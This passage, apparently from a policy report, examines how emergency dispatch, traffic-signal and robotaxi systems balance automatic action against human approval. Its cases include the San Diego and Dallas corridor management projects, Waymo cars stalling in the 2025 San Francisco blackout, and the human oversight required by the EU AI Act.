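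All the refusals in the two-second case depend on the researchers' choice of age limit, which they acknowledge is only one possible policy. Even the slowest of the 50 decisions met the shortest deadline, so a fixed age limit of three seconds would have allowed all 60 combinations. Whether three seconds is safe depends on how quickly an attacker could alter the roadside computer and use it, which the study doesn't address.

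#### What the test leaves open

Nikou and colleagues point out that the deadline is also too generous for a real junction, because it leaves out the time to send the command and clear the junction. In the ambulance example, the yellow light, the all-red period and the driver's braking margin take 10 seconds even when nobody is crossing. Of the 12 combinations of distance and speed in the study, only 150 metres at 50 km/h would leave enough time. The half-second security check is a small part of the time needed, so a real system would gain more from detecting the vehicle earlier than from shortening the check.

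The study covers one vehicle at a time, approaching one simulated junction at constant speed. Its messages travelled over an ordinary computer network instead of vehicle radio, and the researchers calculated the age of the evidence from the renewal interval rather than measuring it. They didn't test forged vehicle credentials. They also ran the integrity checker on the roadside computer it was checking, so the study can't show that an attacker-controlled computer would be unable to grant requests.

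The system refuses a request when the supporting evidence is too old or the answer comes too late. This keeps an intruder from changing the lights, but it can also deny a genuine ambulance. Someone who flooded the network might therefore delay ambulances without forging anything. Nikou and colleagues measured the slowdown that such an attack would exploit but did not attempt the attack.

### Green routes set from a control room

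A control-room operator can also set green lights along a route by hand. The Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems*, another set of templates, includes a manual command that overrides the normal schedule at a group of junctions. The override lasts until the operator cancels it or a timer runs out. An agency can limit each operator's control by area, time of day and equipment owner.

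Without the timer, traffic on the cross streets would keep waiting if a busy operator forgot to restore the normal schedule.

An operator can start clearing queues several junctions ahead and can coordinate a planned convoy. For an ordinary emergency call, the operator first has to learn the route and find the right junctions, and the crew may change its route on the way. Operator control is also less precise than requests from the vehicle. If a three-minute journey passes ten junctions and each vehicle request holds one junction for 30 seconds, the holds total five minutes. The total rises to 30 minutes if the operator holds all ten junctions for the whole journey. The operator could release each junction as the vehicle passed, but would have to watch the vehicle throughout.

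Vehicles can request green lights automatically while an operator plans unusual journeys and deals with conflicts that the signal controllers can't resolve.

### Response plans for two American freeways

A crash on a freeway may require changes at many signals belonging to different cities. In 2006 the US Department of Transportation began a programme called integrated corridor management to coordinate such changes. The department later chose US-75 in Dallas and I-15 in San Diego for demonstrations. Software at both sites recommended response plans, which could send drivers onto other roads and change the signal timing there.

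In *Dallas Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Project*, Miller, Bouattoura and colleagues (2015) report that the Dallas agencies had approved over 400 plans in advance. The agencies divided the freeway into sections and prepared up to four types of response for each direction. The mildest sent drivers a short way along the frontage road, which runs beside the freeway. The software could recommend this response if the incident affected at least one lane, freeway traffic had slowed to under 30 mph, the queue was between half a mile and a mile long, and the frontage road was still moving at over 20 mph. The most extensive response also used a parallel street and light rail.

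San Diego agreed the rules in advance and let software assemble the traffic plans, as Dion and Skabardonis (2015) describe in *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System*. When traffic departed from its normal pattern, the system created an event for operators to confirm. The software then checked which signals, ramp meters (lights that control entry to the freeway) and message signs were available. It combined these into several plans, simulated the next hour under each and recommended the one with the best result.

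The agencies limited which equipment the software could use. It could not use a message sign that was showing a child abduction alert, for example, and local operators could withdraw their own signals. In July 2014 the agencies allowed detours near schools, but only during the summer holidays. A condition like this lets people apply their local knowledge once, before an incident, instead of checking every plan for schools.

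### Who had to accept each plan

Dallas required more approval than San Diego, even though its agencies had approved the plans in advance. A coordinator accepted or rejected each plan the software recommended. The software then sent accepted plans to the agencies involved, which reported whether they were ready and what they had decided. Prior approval meant that nobody had to design a diversion during an incident, but the software still needed permission to start one.

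The Dallas team later decided to drop the coordinator's approval and send plans directly to the agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Sites*. The 2015 project report still describes the coordinator's step, so it is unclear when or whether the change took effect. The agencies would still have had to carry out the plans.

In San Diego, an agency received a request whenever a plan would affect its equipment. It could answer each request or allow automatic approval in advance. When the system officially started in March 2014, a plan needed an operator's approval, and an unanswered request counted as a refusal. The agencies reversed that default the same month, so a plan went ahead unless an operator rejected it in time.

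The default for unanswered requests matters more when several agencies have to approve a plan. If a plan needs four agencies and each misses one request in ten, all four will answer only about 66% of the time. When silence means refusal, about a third of good plans will fail or run without some of their equipment. A partial plan can be worse than none, for instance if a sign sends drivers onto a street where the signals still run their normal timing.

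The San Diego schedule also planned automatic approval for most recommended actions in its later phases, but operators at Caltrans, the state transport department, would still review messages on freeway signs. The extra check made sense because a wrong message can send thousands of drivers to a blocked road, while a poor signal plan delays traffic.

San Diego's operators had practised with the system before it controlled anything. For two months in 2013 they only received notifications. For the next two they authorised commands that the system didn't send. After that, their approvals changed real signals and signs. The practice period let the agencies look for missing rules without disrupting traffic.

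### How fast the plans were

Neither project report gives a measured time from an incident to a change on the road. The best indication for San Diego is the minimum time a plan had to run. Dion and Skabardonis explain that this minimum corresponds to the time needed to evaluate a plan, request a change and receive confirmation. The team raised it from 15 to 22 minutes in late 2014, partly so that a second incident would not displace the response to the first.

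A 22-minute cycle uses more than a third of the hour that the software simulates. Saving two minutes on approval would help, but could leave most of the delay. A two-minute wait would be far too long for pre-emption, but a traffic queue can last an hour or more, so a late plan may still be useful as long as conditions haven't changed since the software chose it.

### Why the software rarely changed anything

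In Dallas, Miller and colleagues counted recommendations by month from October 2013 to December 2014. Two months had missing figures. In the rest, the corridor had 1,405 events during operating hours, and the software made 301 recommendations. Of these, 55 were "implementable", about one for every 26 events, and the other 246 only provided information. The counts don't show how many of the 55 the agencies carried out.

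One reason was probably that the agencies had activated only some of the response strategies, adding them as new signal timing plans were introduced. Faster approval can't help a street carry diverted traffic if the street has no suitable timing plan.

In San Diego, the agencies carried out very few plans because most scored below the minimum for use. At first the software had to predict a 25% reduction in delay. The team cut this to 18% and then to 8% in May 2014, and had reached 6% by May 2015, but most plans scored between −5 and +5. In the two weeks from 28 February 2015, 61 events triggered planning and the software made 315 evaluations, which included the option of doing nothing.

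Some team members didn't want to lower the threshold further, because frequent changes might disrupt the corridor. They had reason to be careful, since a predicted gain of 3% may be smaller than the error in the simulation, and an operator reviewing the plan would be unlikely to tell a real gain from a false one. In the decision rule, *d* would be low for this kind of mistake.

The scores were sometimes wrong. When a crash blocked the road, sensors beyond it recorded very few vehicles. The data source often classed these readings as faulty, so the software replaced them with historical figures, as if traffic were still flowing. This caused large, sudden swings in the scores until the team corrected the problem in November 2014. An operator who approved plans one at a time might not have noticed, but the team met regularly to review the system's events and results. Letting a system act and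 reviewing its decisions later can reveal a repeated error that is hard to see in any single decision.

### Effects on traffic

The main early estimate of the benefits came from a 2010 simulation study, done before the system was built. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) on the I-15 Corridor in San Diego* (2011) reports the estimate as $9.70 in benefits for every dollar spent. Because few plans ran in the first year or so, drivers may have gained much less at first. Dion and Skabardonis say that simulations consistently showed benefits above costs, but they wrote before the full evaluation was available.

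The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* describes the project as a successful demonstration of technologies that improve the corridor's throughput, a judgement that covers the whole system. The Federal Highway Administration's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program*, written after the evaluations of both sites ended in 2017, also credits the approach with better data sharing, agreed rules and more trust between agencies. These gains could exist even if the software never changed a signal.

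Comparing Dallas with San Diego can't isolate the effect of approval, because the two sites had different roads, agencies and software. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrated corridor management initiative* (2012), the framework for the national evaluation, notes that each site was introducing a set of strategies. If traffic improved more in San Diego, the cause could be its signals, its traveller information or its time-out default.

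A comparison within San Diego has problems too. The agencies changed the default in the same month the system officially started, which left almost no period of normal operation under the old rule. They then changed the score threshold twice in May and the planning interval in June.

San Diego could have tested the default by choosing at random, for each eligible incident, whether no response counted as approval or rejection, while keeping every other setting fixed. The city would then have measured the time until signals changed and the delay to drivers on all the affected roads. But so few plans passed the threshold that the trial might have taken years.

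## Robotaxis waiting for confirmation at dark traffic lights, San Francisco 2025

When a driverless taxi run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could cross a junction, it stayed where it was until someone answered. Similarly, in San Diego, an unanswered request to change the signals at first counted as a refusal. Waymo's staff usually answered promptly, but on 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood still at junctions and in traffic lanes, and at least three got in the way of firefighters or an ambulance crew.

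### When a car asks for confirmation

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then crosses in turn. It usually does this alone, but when its software has low confidence, it first asks a remote worker for confirmation, a form of graded autonomy. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that cars wait for the answer so that they don't enter a junction when they shouldn't.

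The remote workers answer a specific question rather than steer the car, and the car's software can use or reject the answer, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped car.

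Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. Three days after the blackout, the company said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that the checks had worked well in smaller outages.

### 20 December, hour by hour

The times below come mainly from Waymo's filing and from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services. The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

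| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the outage, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and move it |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out for 7th and Natoma streets, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 | City staff first call Waymo about the ambulance |
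| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports to the city about robotaxis reach their peak |

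The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not say how ill the patient was.

The backlog of requests probably doesn't explain why the car at the substation was in the way, because that happened more than two hours before the surge. Waymo said its cars were having no notable trouble with dark lights then.

After the suspension, cars still had to park or drive back to a depot past the same dark lights. This may be why the reports peaked after 6:00, although some people may have called late.

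### What the figures count

At a conference with the regulator in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo released some figures three weeks later, and the city then released its own.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals crossed that day | Waymo |
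| 829 | Cars that spent any time in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more by those cars, for any reason | Waymo |
| Over 96% | Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | Waymo |
| 31 | Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, the longest lasting 53 minutes | SFMTA |
| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before | SFMTA |

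There were 1,593 stops but only 829 cars in the area, so many cars must have stopped more than once. Several accounts confuse stops with cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) and Office of Senator Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* give similar numbers of stalled vehicles.

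If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark lights, the robotaxis would have made about one long stop for every four or five crossings. The true rate was lower, because Waymo's count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams and behind other stopped vehicles.

The 96% figure describes how the stops ended, so it counts a car that drove on after 40 minutes the same as one that drove on after two. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, pointed out that Waymo had not disclosed the number of requests, the response times or the length of the stops. It also objected that the count leaves out stops under two minutes, which can still cause long lines of traffic when the lights are out.

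Waymo told KQED that someone had to fetch 62 cars, SFCTA reported at least 63, and the city estimated up to 64 from the 96% figure. The city and Waymo differ more on how often police or firefighters had to move a car. Waymo knew of two instances, while the city found at least four in its records and thought the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. Robotaxis blocked public transport in seven of the city's 42 incidents, and one of those seven delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

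SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the outage. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. The large majority of the dispatchers' calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. The evidence is strongest for incidents where someone recorded a particular car blocking a particular crew. It is much less clear how much the stalled cars added to congestion across the city.

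### How a backlog builds

Suppose 35 remote workers each clear one request a minute. They can keep up when 30 requests arrive each minute. If the traffic lights go out and requests rise to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 15 a minute.

| Minutes after the rise | Cars waiting | Wait for the newest request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | About 2 minutes |
| 10 | 150 | About 4 minutes |
| 20 | 300 | Nearly 9 minutes |

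The backlog takes longer to clear than to form. If requests fall back to 30 a minute after 20 minutes, the workers can clear only five of the waiting cars a minute, so the backlog of 300 lasts another hour.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. If taking cars off the road cut requests to ten a minute, the workers could clear the backlog from a five-minute surge in three minutes, while the backlog from a 20-minute surge would take them 12. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge.

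The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In practice, a waiting car can't send another request about the next junction, which slows the growth. But it can block other robotaxis, which may then need help too.

The real numbers don't fit a simple shortage of workers. Even if all 7,000 or so crossings had taken place between noon and 6 p.m., they would have averaged only about 20 a minute. Seventy workers, each clearing one request a minute, should have coped even if every crossing had needed confirmation. So the requests probably came in bursts, took much longer than a minute each, or competed with requests from elsewhere.

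How Waymo handled the queue may also have contributed. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could create longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking one another, so answering requests in the order they arrived might have meant helping a car that couldn't move until the one in front did.

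Sorting requests by urgency would shorten the wait for the most serious cases. In the example, 35 workers together finish a request about every two seconds, so a car blocking an ambulance would wait a few seconds at the front of the queue instead of nearly nine minutes at the back. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage, according to SFCTA.

### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

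On an ordinary day, cars need help for mostly unrelated reasons, such as roadworks or a badly parked lorry, so busy and quiet moments tend to cancel out. If requests arrive independently at an average of 30 a minute, about one minute in six will have more than 35, but the extra requests soon clear. Twenty minutes in a row with 50 requests each would practically never happen by chance.

During a blackout, hundreds of cars encounter dark traffic lights at the same time. Suppose 600 cars are in the affected area and each reaches a dark light every three minutes, which makes 200 crossings a minute. If the cars send a confirmation request at one light in four, the workers receive 50 requests a minute. If they send one at every light, the workers receive 200, and the company would need 165 more workers than it has on duty, who would have little to do on almost all other days.

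Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told city supervisors in March 2026 that the company analyses demand in detail and can add remote workers to match it. This works for predictable demand, such as on a busy Saturday night, but in a sudden blackout the extra workers have to be available within minutes.

City supervisor Bilal Mahmood was more concerned that some of the workers were in the Philippines. Jain said their location had made no difference. He is probably right about response time, because a signal typically takes 0.25 seconds to travel between a car and a worker abroad, compared with 0.15 seconds for a worker in the United States.

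The surge also seems to have slowed answers on the hotline that dispatchers use to report an obstruction, and Waymo blamed it for the delays, according to SFCTA. The 31 calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the city says its staff spent most of that time on hold.

### Standing still as the default

Having a single robotaxi wait for confirmation on a quiet street is cautious and mainly delays its passengers. The harm per car rises as more cars wait, because together they can block a junction. In the decision rule, *c(T)* therefore depends on the number of other cars waiting as well as the length of the delay.

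Smith wants the industry's technical standard to set minimum requirements for a safe fallback. He says a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably get a lower automation rating. A car could instead request confirmation before it reaches the junction and pull over if nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds. This wouldn't work on every street, but Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park when it suspended service, so they could do it in at least some places.

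### Telling the whole fleet about an outage

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of confirmation requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout and send that information to its cars. Jain said that in a regionwide outage, cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so staff notice a blackout sooner.

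Waymo has given its cars standing permission to cross dark junctions without confirmation once it has declared an outage, much as traffic-signal engineers decide in advance when an ambulance may get a green light. One declaration replaces hundreds of separate answers, so even if a person takes two minutes to check that the outage is real, all the cars share that one delay.

Asking for confirmation is also less useful in a blackout. Suppose that on an ordinary day, one in five lights that a car classifies as dark is actually working but hidden by glare or a lorry. In a blackout the share might be one in 100, so a remote worker would have far fewer mistakes to catch, while each minute of waiting would do more harm. If the notice also cuts requests from one light in four to one in 20, the 200 crossings a minute in the example produce ten requests a minute, which 35 workers can easily handle.

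But Waymo has to draw the region accurately and keep it up to date. If a car mistakes a working red light for a dark one, it may stop briefly and then drive into cross traffic that has a green light. Power also returns in stages. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that most customers had power back by midday on Sunday, but some waited until Monday afternoon. A wrong marking would affect every car in the region, so the permission should end automatically when a car sees that the lights are working.

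It is also uncertain how well the cars cross without help. The Taxi Workers Alliance relayed claims from social media that some robotaxis drove through dark junctions without stopping that Saturday. The claims are weak evidence, but a company that removes confirmation should check recordings of its cars crossing dark junctions.

### Emergencies that nobody has marked

Smith also said a power cut could take down wireless communications. A car would then receive neither an answer from a remote worker nor the notice that it doesn't need one. It could instead infer an outage itself, for example after meeting three dark lights in a row with no connection.

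In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman said regulators should require robotaxi companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In an earthquake, cars might face blocked roads, fires and crowds as well as dark lights, and permission to cross dark junctions would help with only a small part of that.

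Later events support this doubt. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after San Francisco's fireworks, and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). In November, several more stalled when streets flooded, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Dark traffic lights caused neither problem, so a blackout notice would not have helped.

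Waymo could write a standing permission for each kind of emergency after it happens, but the next one may be of a new kind. The company can prepare more broadly by planning for a sudden rise in confirmation requests, which could have many causes.

### California's 30-second rule

In 2024, California passed Assembly Bill 1777, a law on slow responses to emergency crews, in response to incidents in San Francisco in which driverless cars had impeded firefighters and driven into crime scenes. According to the office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), the bill's author, it would not take effect until 1 July 2026, to give companies time to comply. The law therefore did not yet apply during the blackout, about six months before that date.

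Companies must now keep a dedicated telephone line for public agencies, and a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds (Khorrami Martinez, 2026, *California AB 1777*). If Waymo had met this standard in December, dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total for someone to answer their 31 calls.

Neither Waymo nor the state appears to have published answer times since July, so it is unclear how often companies meet the limit. Waymo told the supervisors in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. The most reliable way to comply would be to reserve some staff for the hotline, although they would be idle much of the time.

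A quick answer doesn't guarantee that the car will move. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so his crews have to do it. The rule also sets no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer to its own request, so a company could answer every dispatcher's call within 30 seconds while hundreds of its cars stood at dark lights.

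The rules also let local emergency officials declare an area closed to driverless cars without a telephone conversation. Companies must then direct their fleets to leave the area within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On 20 December, the city sent companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 asking them to avoid the area of the Grant Avenue fire, and a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message. The new power is likely to work best before cars get stuck, because a car with traffic on all sides can't leave.

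In July 2026 a member of Congress proposed a similar hotline and similar closures nationwide, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

### A wrong answer in Austin

Confirmation can also introduce a mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account is from the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

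The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The car was right to stop, but the worker's answer led it to break the law. Under the decision rule, this is a wrong refusal, since the right action was to stay stopped. Waymo says its software can reject a worker's advice, but it didn't do so here. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurances that cars ignore dangerous advice.

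The senator's office also asked whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. But the worker was in Michigan, and only overseas staff lack US licences. A slow connection is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus was standing still with its signals on.

A single case can't show how often remote workers are wrong. All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to say how often their workers help cars, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. Austin's school district had also reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the school year began, and Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025. The NTSB has described a wrong answer from a remote worker in only one of these incidents. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning.

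Asking a remote worker can still reduce mistakes overall. Suppose an uncertain car would be right in 90% of cases and a remote worker in 98%. Following the worker would reduce mistakes from ten in 100 to two, though the worker would sometimes be wrong when the car was right. A stricter rule would let the car drive on only when its software and the worker both classify the bus as not loading. If their errors were independent, the car would pass a loading bus in about two cases in 1,000. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a poor camera view can cause both to make the same mistake.

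The stricter rule would make cars wait unnecessarily behind some buses, but usually only briefly, because a school bus drives off once the children are aboard. A dark traffic light can stay dark for a day, so requiring the same agreement there would leave cars stuck at junctions again.

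## What European law and official guidance require

Waymo decided for itself when its cars had to wait for a person. Emergency services and road authorities in the European Union will have less freedom, because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of many systems they use. Someone must be able to understand a dispatch or traffic system, override it and stop it, but the Act doesn't require anyone to approve each ambulance dispatch or change of traffic lights. Guidance from the US and its allies puts more emphasis on human approval, but it is voluntary.

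### Which systems the oversight duty covers

The duty applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, many of which Annex III lists by use. Point 2, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list railways. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical help, or decides who gets help first.

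In May 2026 the EU's executive published its reading of these categories, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, but that national authorities are expected to follow them. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The draft's examples include these:

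| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Listens to emergency calls and helps the call taker spot life-threatening ones | Yes |
| Identifies life-threatening calls waiting in a queue and alerts a call taker | Yes |
| Only transcribes calls and picks out keywords | No |
| Forecasts floods or fires | No, unless its purpose is to decide when or where to send responders |
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | Yes, if a "critical entity" uses it |
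| Analyses traffic flow without changing anything | No |

The first example closely resembles the Copenhagen cardiac arrest software. A supplier could not avoid the rules by selling call transcription and call analysis as separate products that work together, because the European Commission would assess them as one system.

The road traffic category is narrower. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft also counts only systems used by a road authority or operator that a member state has formally identified as critical. The same traffic-light software could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another.

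The draft also leaves unclear whether a radar like the one on English motorways would be high-risk if an EU country used AI to run it. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, software that warns electricity grid operators of a likely outage is not high-risk, because it only adds to their options. A radar that alerts an operator to a stopped car looks similar. If the radar closed the lane itself, it would look more like the traffic-light software, which is high-risk. But the grid examples are hard to reconcile, because software that detects anomalies is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions but not when it detects them for an operator to check.

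### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover. The law firm activeMind.legal reproduces the four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
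- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider (the company that supplies the system) judges whether the system qualifies and must document its reasoning. It must also register the system, though the 2026 amendments reduced the information it has to give, according to the law firm Steptoe. A system that profiles people can't qualify.

An approval step alone does not exempt a system from high-risk classification. The European Commission explains that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that software that produces a specific recommendation about a case does more than prepare for a decision. A system that recommends an ambulance therefore stays high-risk even if a dispatcher has to approve every recommendation.

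The draft classifies two similar wildfire systems differently. A system that clearly recommends where to send firefighting staff is high-risk. A system that interprets fire risk in advance, to help commanders decide where to station firefighters, is exempt because its work is preparatory and analysts and a commander confirm the priorities. Both help people decide where firefighters should go, so a small change in how the software words its output might change its legal status.

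### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 sets out the oversight duty. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
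- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, another article of the Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

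None of these abilities is approval before action. An operator can reverse a decision after the system has carried it out, so action with later review could satisfy Article 14. A veto window could too, as could standing permission if somebody watches the system and can withdraw the permission.

Article 14 requires approval in one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not cover dispatch or traffic systems. Its precise wording also suggests that lawmakers explicitly required approval before action where they wanted it.

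### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

The rules for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, including those in points 2 and 5(d), now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI embedded in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The later date may apply to some emergency-call software, because the European Commission treats a call-assessment system under the product rules if it is a medical device and meets certain other conditions.

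Systems already in service when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities, which run many dispatch centres, have a final deadline for bringing their older systems into compliance. SAIG, a Dutch website on the Act, gave this deadline as 2 August 2030, but it did so before the Omnibus took effect.

### Recommending an ambulance and sending one

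Suppose two ambulance services in the EU buy software that listens to emergency calls. At one service, the software recommends an ambulance and a dispatcher decides whether to send it. At the other, the software sends the ambulance and a dispatcher can call it back.

| | Software recommends | Software sends |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under point 5(d) | Yes | Yes |
| Article 14 requires approval of each dispatch | No, but the service has chosen to | No |
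| What the dispatcher must be able to do | Understand the recommendation and disregard it | Notice a wrong dispatch, call the vehicle back and switch off automatic dispatch |
| If the dispatcher does nothing | No ambulance goes | The ambulance keeps going |
| Likely failure of oversight | The dispatcher agrees out of habit, or ignores good advice | The dispatcher notices too late |

Both services need trained staff and a way to keep working if they stop the software. Callers would still be waiting if a dispatch system stopped, so a "safe state" has to include someone ready to take over the calls. Similarly, standing still was not always safe for Waymo's cars.

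Article 14 does not specify how quickly a person must be able to step in. If the software sends an ambulance in the wrong direction, the crew loses about 40 seconds driving out and back if the dispatcher notices after 20 seconds, and about six minutes if the dispatcher notices after three. The dispatcher could override the system in both cases. California, by contrast, gives robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency crews.

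There is no time limit on approval. A dispatcher who takes two minutes to confirm each recommendation can still disregard it. The best legal argument against such a slow step is that Article 14 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety. An approval step that kept patients waiting but caught few mistakes would work against that aim. No regulator or court has yet said how much delay is too much.

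The 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk, so it doesn't help with this. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance on complying with the duties is due to follow. That guidance could recommend that providers compare the time a person needs to intervene with the time budget for the action.

Laws other than the Act also matter. National ambulance rules could still require a dispatcher to authorise every vehicle, and regional rules determine who may send a public warning in Valencia.

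### Guidance for machines that control equipment

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice for infrastructure operators, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, and the agencies give automating vehicle traffic flow as an example. Ambulance dispatch software fits this definition less clearly, because it mostly sends instructions to people.

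The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. This is closer to approval before action than anything Article 14 requires of traffic systems, but it still allows some AI control without a human. They also suggest adding points where a person can intervene when AI is changing the control logic, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold. Under this form of graded autonomy, a traffic system could make small timing changes alone and refer unusual ones to an engineer.

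The guidance urges caution because problems with an active system "can escalate before operators become aware of them". This is a good reason to limit what the software may do, but a weaker reason to require human approval when the danger itself escalates faster than an operator can respond. The guidance discusses delay mainly as the risk that AI will be too slow for the equipment it controls, and does not assess the harm from waiting for a person.

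CISA is more specific than the Act about what should happen when AI fails. It says operators should set thresholds for abandoning the AI and have a way to return to manual control or conventional automation. Conventional automation is useful in traffic control, where people may be too slow or too few to take over. For instance, if an AI system that adjusts traffic lights fails, the lights can return to a fixed schedule while an engineer investigates.

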